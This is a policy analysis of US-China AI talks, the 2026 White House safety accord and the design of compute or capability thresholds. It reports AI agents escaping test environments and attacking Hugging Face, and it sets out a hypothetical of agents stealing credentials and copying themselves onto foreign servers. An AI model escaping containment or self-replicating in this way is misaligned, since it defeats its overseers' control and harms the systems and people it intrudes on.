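Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came mainly from the White House and the State Department, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese one. The two sides issued no joint statement. By their own accounts, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

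In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this commitment in their summaries of the meeting, in nearly the same words. It covered the decision to launch but not the use of AI to detect an incoming attack or recommend a response, so a faulty warning could still mislead the person making that decision. Neither side offered a way to check compliance, and neither had to give up a weapon or an announced plan.

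### Beijing and New York

President Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 was the first by an American president since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) begins with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". In *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, counted few major new deals and thought the strategic competition had not changed.

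The visit seems to have produced an intention to talk about AI. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited it with helping to move AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". The introduction to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists in science and technology ties, called the promise of the newly announced consultation channels "uncertain".

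The idea of an incident channel developed in New York on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, and as part of consultations on the economy and trade.

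Diplomats and security officials had conducted the Geneva talks. Putting AI on the trade negotiators' agenda has the advantage that they meet often and both presidents pay attention to their results. But either side can hold up progress on AI safety to get a better deal on tariffs or farm goods, and trade negotiators may know little about how a model could deceive its developer.

### Two accounts of the September agreement

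Trump and Xi held talks in Washington on 24 and 25 September. The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the second evening, and China's State Council published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the three-sentence passage on AI from each account.

| | White House | State Council |
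|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides agree on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | A bilateral communication channel "for SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel "for AI incidents" |
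| Name for the technology | Both countries agreed to say "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout |

The two texts match closely on substance. The White House wording would have allowed an exchange in October, while the Chinese wording requires one in November, so a November meeting would satisfy both. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that the governments already counted an earlier one, presumably the talks in New York.

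The American and Chinese accounts differ most clearly over the name for artificial intelligence. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House said Xi had agreed to the new term, but Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) does not mention such an agreement.

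The name could affect which warnings officials send. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, which does not yet exist. An official who read "SI incidents" that way might never send a warning, while one who read it as Trump does could send one about any chatbot. The Chinese term avoids this confusion but is just as vague about how serious an incident must be.

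### Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent said in a speech in New York that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). This agenda was more ambitious than the September texts had suggested. If the two governments compared how they test models, they would do some of the work that the International Network of AI safety institutes does without China.

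Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during an Asia-Pacific summit. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed on a rule for military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing it in three ways:

- humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes";
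- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

If a drone finds and destroys a single truck, a person must take part in the decision under the first version, but under the other two a person is needed only if the strike counts as major. The meaning of "involved" is also unclear. An officer who approves 200 targets in an hour has an average of 18 seconds for each, and is still involved. The leaders in Lima had spoken of human control, a stricter standard, but they applied it only to nuclear weapons.

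China's account is different. Xinhua's *Xi Jinping rencontre Donald Trump, appelant aux efforts continus* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. This was a recommendation about AI in general, and it doesn't contradict Bessent. China has also argued at the United Nations that people should keep the final decision in military uses of AI, so it has no obvious reason to object to his version. But Washington would find it hard to hold Beijing to wording from an American official's television interview.

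Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military pledge would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety, and also that Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The "minimum guardrails" may be the military pledge under another name, and a news aggregator's report is weak evidence of a broader agreement.

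### Did the November dialogue take place?

The public record does not settle this. The talks were still due on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Korea Times had suggested in September that the "next exchange" meant the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the exchange took place on 19 November and produced the pledge Bessent described.

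The leaders had an hour and also discussed trade, Iran and Taiwan, so they are very unlikely to have worked through how to test a frontier model. By early December, neither government appears to have announced a separate session of officials or published any result from one. The officials may have met privately, or the session may have been delayed.

The trade talks, by comparison, suggest that the two governments can quickly show that a new body is working when they want to. They set up a Board of Trade after the Beijing summit, and it held its first meeting by video on 13 November. China's Commerce Ministry announced this six days later and said that a working group on agriculture would meet soon, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

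### What an incident channel needs

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some commentators have compared the planned channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Setting up a line is easier than making it work, because officials must also know when to use it, whom they will reach and what the other side will do.

A telephone link between governments is useful only if both sides are willing to answer, and the United States and China have already had trouble with this. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers. China declined, although the two militaries had had a telephone link since 2008.

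The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, is an example of a more complete arrangement. It specifies the kinds of facility it covers and requires a country to warn others if a radioactive release could affect them. The warning must include the time, place and nature of the accident. Each country must also name a contact who is available at all times.

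| What the channel needs | Why it matters | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of an incident | Officials must know when to send a warning | No agreed definition. The Americans proposed national security threats, and Bessent has spoken of serious incidents involving a country's own models |
| Staffed contacts | A warning must reach someone who understands it and can act | No named office on either side |
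| A duty to warn and to answer | A government may prefer to stay silent | Bessent said each side should be able to send prompt warnings, but not that it must. Nothing on what follows an alert |

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published telephone number would attract hoaxes and hackers. But the definition should be public, because developers cannot report the right events to their governments unless they know what the governments are looking for.

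There is also a case for leaving the definition loose at first, because negotiators could spend years on it and a strict threshold would give officials an excuse not to call about something new. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, makes the more basic point that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Officials who had exchanged routine messages for a year would probably settle many borderline cases without a definition. But that argument depends on regular contact, which the two governments have yet to show they have.

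### An agent escapes

Suppose an American developer is testing a group of AI agents one Friday night and the agents break out, as OpenAI's did before they attacked Hugging Face. They steal passwords and copy themselves onto rented servers in several countries. By Saturday morning, some are running inside a Shanghai cloud company that serves a port, and Chinese engineers trace the intrusion to California.

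American officials can warn Beijing about an escape only if they know it has happened. California's SB 53, the only one of the three state laws already in force, would give the developer up to 15 days to report it to a state office. In that time, the escaped agents could take more than 50,000 actions if they worked at the pace of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

If the developer does tell Washington at once, officials still have to decide whether this is an incident. Nobody has been hurt, and the agents have so far stolen only passwords and computing time. The definition the Americans proposed in New York would require someone to judge whether it threatened national security, and whose. China might consider an intruder near a port much more threatening than the developer would.

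To act on the warning, Chinese engineers would want to know which servers the agents were using, how they spread and how to stop them. Some of this information would reveal security flaws in American software, or abilities of a model that the developer had not released. American officials would therefore have a reason to send a vague warning, which would do less to help China contain the agents.

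The warning could help most by showing that the intrusion was an accident, because Chinese officials might otherwise take it for an American cyberattack and retaliate. But a government that had launched an attack could also send such a warning as a cover story.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a warning could help. Suppose Chinese officials think an intrusion of this kind is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. They expect Washington to send a warning after 90% of accidents and, as a cover story, after 30% of attacks. Of 100 accidents and 100 attacks, 120 would come with a warning, and 30 of those would be attacks. A warning would therefore lower the officials' estimate of the chance that the intrusion was an attack from 50% to 25%.

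If no warning comes, 10 accidents and 70 attacks remain, so the chance of an attack rises to almost 88%. If the US government sends no warning only because the developer has not told it about an accident, Chinese officials could mistake the accident for an attack, and with more confidence than if the channel had never existed. They might allow for this possibility, but it would be safer to require developers to report accidents to the federal government within hours.

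If the agents had escaped from a Chinese developer, the Chinese government would probably have known sooner, because China's deadline for reporting such incidents is usually four hours. The US government would then have depended on the Chinese government's willingness to admit that a Chinese company had lost control of its AI.

### Chips and computing power

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has loosened and tightened the restrictions several times. In late November 2026 the most advanced chip that Chinese companies could buy with a licence was Nvidia's H200, which Bessent described as second-tier. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power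 they could not buy.

The controls matter because the United States has far more computing power than China. The research group Epoch AI estimated that in March 2025 about 75% of the computing performance in its global dataset of AI supercomputers was in the United States and about 15% was in China. These shares are rough because the dataset covers only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers. Bessent said in November 2026 that China was trying to build its own chips and was "probably many years behind", although he had an interest in presenting the controls as a success.

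This gap makes it hard to design a limit that both countries would consider fair, because each can describe the rule it prefers as equal treatment. Suppose the United States has five units of computing power for every one in China. If both cut their use by a fifth, the United States still has five times as much, and China has agreed to stay behind. If both accept a ceiling of two units, the United States gives up 60% of its computing power while China can double its own.

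American officials have a serious argument for the controls, since chips that train a commercial model can also train one for cyberattacks or weapons, and no agreement yet restrains China from building such models. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. Amodei's case for combining export controls with a slowdown also depends on keeping that lead.

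China sees the same policy as a reason to distrust the talks, and its diplomats have objected to it since the Geneva meeting. The 16 November measures came at a bad time for diplomacy, but the leaders still met.

The United States could offer to relax the controls in return for limits on dangerous models, but it is unclear how much China would want that. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s, which suggests that Beijing would rather build its own industry than depend on chips that Washington could withhold again. But Chinese companies' use of rented foreign data centres suggests that they still want more computing power than they can get at home. The offer may become less attractive as Chinese chips improve.

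### Military rivalry and distrust

Both armed forces want AI because it could help them find targets and react faster than an enemy. Keeping a person in every decision is therefore a disadvantage, particularly against an opponent who may not be doing the same. The United States also resisted moving quickly towards binding rules in the UN talks on autonomous weapons that ended two days after the Shenzhen meeting.

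The pledge Bessent described would be very difficult to verify. Software determines whether a person or a program makes a decision, and either side could change it overnight, whereas an inspector might be able to count missiles. The pledge could still influence how militaries train officers and which systems they buy. It would probably be weakest in a war, when communications fail and speed matters most.

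A war over Taiwan is the obvious danger. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the United States to handle the island properly and avoid a major setback in relations, according to Xinhua. In September the two militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports both this agreement and the AI channel, but the governments have not explained how the two would work together. Officials would need to know which one to use if a military drone malfunctioned because of its AI.

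Each government also suspects the other of spying. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, the head of Nvidia resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Bessent said the leaders did not discuss it. Such suspicions would make it harder to exchange the technical details that a useful warning requires, because a rival could also use them to improve its models or attack the other side's systems.

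### What each government wants

The Trump administration wants to reduce the risk of a dangerous misunderstanding without accepting limits from abroad. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The administration has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. A direct channel with China suits this position because no third country takes part.

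Trump's statements may weaken his negotiators' position. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said in Washington that the technology must develop under human control. In terms of the earlier game, a president who sees little danger and much value in winning faces a prisoner's dilemma. Bessent's speech suggests that at least part of the administration takes the risk more seriously.

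China wants communication, human control and recognition as an equal. These aims support each other, since a dialogue with the United States presents China as one of the two powers that matter in AI. But China also tells smaller countries that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. A private arrangement with the United States does not contradict that position, but each issue the two powers settle between themselves leaves less for other countries to decide.

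### How much was gained?

The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reports that some analysts thought the AI channel was the most important result of the Washington summit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) finds no major breakthrough, but reports that other analysts valued the new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating.

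AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), another Reuters report, cites analysts whose assessment after Shenzhen was harsher. They thought Trump had gained little from three summits in a year, while Xi had strengthened his position in the world. They were judging the whole relationship, and Xi's gain in prestige does not necessarily make an AI agreement less useful to the United States, because a warning about an escaped agent would help whichever country received it.

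George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, took a more patient view, telling Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls and that starting with something easy could build trust. He may be right, but trust built through farm trade might not survive a cyberattack. An incident channel is also one of the easier things to agree on, because it requires neither country to slow down or give up any chips.

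The talks have gone further than in 2024, when the Geneva meeting led to no second round. The governments have now agreed to a dialogue, at least on paper, and the Treasury Secretary is working on it. But they have not published enough about the incident channel for a developer to know what to report, and it is doubtful that the channel could handle a real escape. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

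## The White House accord, September to December 2026

On 29 September 2026, four days after his talks with Xi Jinping ended, President Trump signed an AI safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the leaders of six American companies. The companies promised to monitor their models, hire outside auditors and have their boards oversee the work. They did not agree on a penalty for breaking these promises, and did not set deadlines until 3 December. On the day of the signing, a Republican senator blocked a bill that would have made safety testing compulsory.

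### The four commitments

The accord's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and it has one page of text and one of signatures. The signatories began from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

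1. Technical controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as they should, during both training and deployment. They cover areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and are meant to keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work as intended.
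4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

The promise about hacking was a response to recent events. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that three of the six companies, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments.

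Large public companies control their financial accounts in much the same way, with internal checks, an outside audit firm and a board committee. One advantage is that directors can learn of a problem that executives would prefer to ignore. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee that heard directly from the safety staff might have acted on those warnings, if its members had been more cautious than the executives.

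The signatories asked auditors to check whether a company's monitoring works as intended, but not to judge whether it catches enough. For example, if a company designs its monitoring to catch half of a model's attempts to break out of a test, and it does catch half, the auditor can truthfully report that it works as intended.

According to Deutscher's *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026), leading developers already had several of the measures in place, and these had not prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The accord will therefore improve safety mainly if the auditors and directors find weaknesses the companies have missed and insist that the companies fix them.

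### Who signed and who did not

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. The other four signatories were chief executives: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). Later White House statements list SpaceX, which now includes xAI.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though both had joined the White House commitments of 2023. It is unclear why. Microsoft does not seem to object to safety standards in general. Two weeks later its president, Brad Smith, called for "real and effective" ones and outlined the company's own proposals, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026). Their absence leaves a sizeable gap, because both companies build their own models and sell access to other developers' models through their cloud services.

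The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg described the accord as a start that "the whole industry could come to". In December, however, the administration set deadlines with the same six companies.

### What the accord leaves out

The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. No agency is responsible for enforcing it. Companies do not have to disclose their auditors' findings to the public or the government, and the accord gives no one, including the auditors, the power to stop a release. The signatories also set no threshold at which a risk becomes too high. In this respect they promised less than companies did in Seoul in 2024, when they said they would halt if they could not keep risks below their own limits.

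Trump called the accord "morally binding". Asked about misuse of frontier models, he said "we are going to nab them" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers, so it might have had grounds to pursue a developer that falsely claimed to be keeping its promises.

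The accord leaves much to each company's discretion. Suppose that a week before a launch, a developer's monitoring shows that its new model sometimes tries to escape from its test environment. The internal team confirms the problem, the auditor reports that the monitoring works, and the board committee asks for a repair. The executives launch on schedule and say that a repair will follow in the spring. They have arguably kept the accord, because it requires the company to fix the problem but sets no deadline and does not require it to delay the launch until the problem is fixed. The company might never tell the public about the problem.

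The duty to repair still puts some pressure on the company. If the company had not fixed the problem by the summer, there would be written reports showing that the committee members knew about it, which could embarrass them or count against the company in court.

### The task force

At the signing, Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Within a week he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also handles the AI talks with China (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

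The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. It has 120 days to work out how the government should handle the rapid development of AI. It commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology on three areas of risk, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
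- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses;
- control of the models and accountability for them.

The accord covers more than the June executive order on testing, which dealt only with hacking ability. Its third area could include loss of control. If the 120 days run from the October meeting, they end in mid-February 2027, and the companies' auditors may have little to report by then.

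### The deadlines of 3 December

On 3 December the leaders of the task force met the six companies and agreed on the first dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists these dates from a White House statement.

| Deadline | What each company will do | How firm the promise is |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Firm |
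| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Firm, but with no date for finishing an audit |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Firm for the announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Firm, but with no stated level |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | An aim |

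"Firm" here means only that the companies made the promise without qualification. A company that misses a date faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The task force's chairs and the company leaders agreed on the dates together, according to a Semafor account quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

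The deadlines are in a slightly odd order. Companies must hire an auditor by the end of December but do not need minimum standards until the end of January, so an auditor who started work at once might have no standards to audit against. The board committee's meeting is due on the same day as the standards, so unless a company finishes them early, its directors will be reviewing compliance with rules that have only just come into force.

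The dates make the accord easier to check. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has "robust" controls, but on 1 January a journalist can ask each of the six companies which auditor it has hired, if any, and even a refusal to answer would be informative.

### What is undefined about the auditors

The accord names no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). The December deadlines did not settle how an audit would work. Illinois has answered most of these questions in its new AI safety law, which will require audits from January 2028.

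| Question | The accord and the December deadlines | The Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies? | An "independent" auditor or evaluator, with no definition of independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result |
| What do they see? | Not specified | Unredacted documents, though the developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises |
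| When do they finish? | Not specified | An audit every year |
| Who reads the report? | The board committee. Nobody else is entitled to it | The public gets a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days |

Each of these gaps could make an audit nearly worthless. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. If it also decides what the auditor sees, it can leave out the models it uses only internally, which are often its most capable.

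The companies could fill the gaps without a new law. They agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and they could use those meetings to adopt a common definition of an audit. Deutscher points out that AIUC, a start-up, had published a framework for AI safety audits a year earlier, with input from several AI companies and more than 250 executives of large corporations. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators working inside their companies and might count them as auditors.

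That last solution would be quick, but it might mix up two different jobs. An evaluator tests what a model can do, such as whether it can plan a cyberattack. An auditor also needs to find out whether the company ran all the tests it promised and what executives did with the results.

### The bill that failed on the same day

On 24 September Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, planned to ask the Senate to pass a bill requiring safety testing before developers release new AI models (Belmore (2026), in *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). He asked the Senate to pass the bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, on 29 September, within hours of the signing at the White House.

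Warner asked for unanimous consent, a quick procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The objection does not show how many senators would have voted for the bill.

Cruz may have objected because he had his own bill to protect. He chairs the Commerce Committee and had been working on AI safety legislation with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in mid-September that a draft from the Senate negotiators would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Amodei had called for roughly the same blocking power in June.

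By then, the senators in the talks were already divided over how far to go, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, though she still considered their bill the most likely route to a law that year. On the morning of the signing, Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks had stalled. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. He said his committee could take up the bill only between the November election and the start of the new Congress.

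Warner promised to keep pushing his bill but expected Congress to be away until after the election on 3 November. Neither bill appears to have advanced by early December. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its new term begins in January has to start again.

Cruz and Klobuchar had failed to agree on legislation before anyone signed the accord, so the accord alone does not explain why the legislation failed. But it gave senators who were in no hurry a reason to wait and see how the companies behaved.

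### The case for company responsibility now

On the day of the signing, Vance said the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump compared the accord to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

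One reason to start with companies is speed. Six chief executives and presidents can sign a page in an afternoon, whereas governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years and have only just agreed to draft a text. The administration also rejects global governance of AI, so it would not want safety at American developers to depend on an agreement with other countries. OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face, and putting better controls on them did not require China's consent.

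The principle that every company is responsible for its own technology also means that a company cannot use its competitors' behavior as an excuse. Some promises in Anthropic's safety policy depend on what competitors do, but the accord's four commitments apply whether or not a rival keeps them. Bengio had made a similar demand at the Security Council six days earlier, when he rejected the companies' argument that competition trapped them.

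This reasoning applies to measures that barely reduce a company's lead, such as hiring an auditor. Stopping training for six months would probably put a developer far behind its competitors, but the accord does not include such a pause. The accord can reduce the risk of careless accidents while companies and governments argue about limits, but an agreement on limits is still needed.

Trump also defended self-policing by saying it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into the models because they were so complex. This reason is less convincing, because CAISI already tests models before release and the accord itself relies on outsiders to assess the companies' controls.

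### The critics' case

Safety advocates responded that "morally binding" does not mean enforceable. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks would take "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" that lead developers to make unsafe decisions. The accord does none of these things directly.

Recent history also supports the critics. Fifteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. When Apple joined them, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation." Developers kept many of the easier promises, but four later weakened their promises to halt. The 2023 signatories also agreed to publish reports on their models' capabilities and safety tests, but the new accord requires no public reports.

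The public seems to want more than self-policing. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development.

It is also unclear whether this White House would hold the companies to their word. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation is a good reason to want an enforcer independent of the President, though it does not show that OpenAI received favourable terms, and Anthropic signed the same document while fighting the Pentagon in court.

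Companies may keep to the accord even though no one enforces it. The Commerce Department had shown in June that it could shut down a developer's best model, so a company might keep its voluntary promises rather than risk provoking the government. Private lawsuits add to the pressure. OpenAI faces a class action over the attack on Hugging Face, in which the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company. In a similar case, a developer that had promised to monitor its models but failed to would find it harder to argue that it had been careful. These pressures are unpredictable, though, and a lawsuit usually comes after the harm.

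### Could it become law?

The signatories committed to the measures but acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn them into "laws or regulations". Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks, according to Basu, treated it as an achievement in itself.

Pledges have become law before, as when California's SB 53 required companies to follow the kind of safety policy they had promised in Seoul. The News International notes that internal controls and outside auditors already appear in state and draft federal rules. If the six companies spend 2027 working with auditors, legislators will be able to see what an audit costs and what it finds. Companies that already pay for audits also have less reason to oppose a law requiring their competitors to do the same.

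The accord could also become an industry standard without becoming law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) sees it as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A standard can change faster than a statute, which is useful when models improve every few months, but the companies that have to meet this one would also be writing it.

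A federal law does not seem close. Duball reports Trump continues to oppose one. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who stood with the executives after the meeting, said technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House report on AI, and called consensus "elusive".

If Congress does act, the value of a federal law will depend heavily on whether it overrides state AI laws, as the Senate negotiators' draft would have done. A federal law that copied the accord's four commitments and added a regulator, published audits and penalties would be a large improvement on the accord. But if Congress enacted only the accord's text and overrode the state laws, the public would lose the audit summaries that Illinois is due to require from 2028.

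## What a shared limit on AI would measure

The companies that signed the White House accord set no level at which a model becomes too dangerous. To set one, they would have to agree on what to measure. The main candidates are the computing power used to train a model, its results on tests of dangerous abilities, and its perplexity, a score of how well it predicts text. Each measure can miss a dangerous model, and each would restrict some developers more than others. For example, a ceiling on computing power would favor the developer that uses it most efficiently.

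### Training compute

Engineers estimate the compute for a training run with a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. For each token, the hardware performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve the prediction.

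Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations (6 × parameters × tokens), just over the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, which the same model would pass after 1.7 trillion tokens. A training run of 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore exceed the EU's threshold but not California's.

Compute is a very useful measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. But it is an increasingly poor guide to what the finished model can do. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

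*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure covers later training as well as the first stage. It calls the news very bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user replied that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much compute to reach the same level of ability. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, so a fixed compute threshold would allow increasingly capable models. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

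Developers also improve models after pretraining through reinforcement learning (RL), in which they reward a model for good answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. They can also let a finished model reason for longer before it answers, without adding to its training compute. Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that such methods undermine laws that treat the scale of pretraining as the main sign of danger.

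One response is to lower the threshold. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for rules on large developers, although it believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals and expects the change to affect it more than most of them. But the experts who oversaw the safety chapter of the EU's Code thought 10^25 was already too low. Both positions are reasonable, because a threshold low enough to include the most efficient developer's best models will also include many ordinary models from less efficient developers.

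### Tests of dangerous abilities

A limit could instead depend on what a model can do, such as how much it helps novices plan how to make a pathogen. Such a test measures the danger much more directly than compute does, but companies do not agree on what result is too high.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ widely in their thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. The table compares Anthropic's 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy with the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

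| Company | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year |
| OpenAI, "High" level | As much help as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| OpenAI, "Critical" level | Fully automated AI research, shown for instance by a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress substantially faster than in the past |

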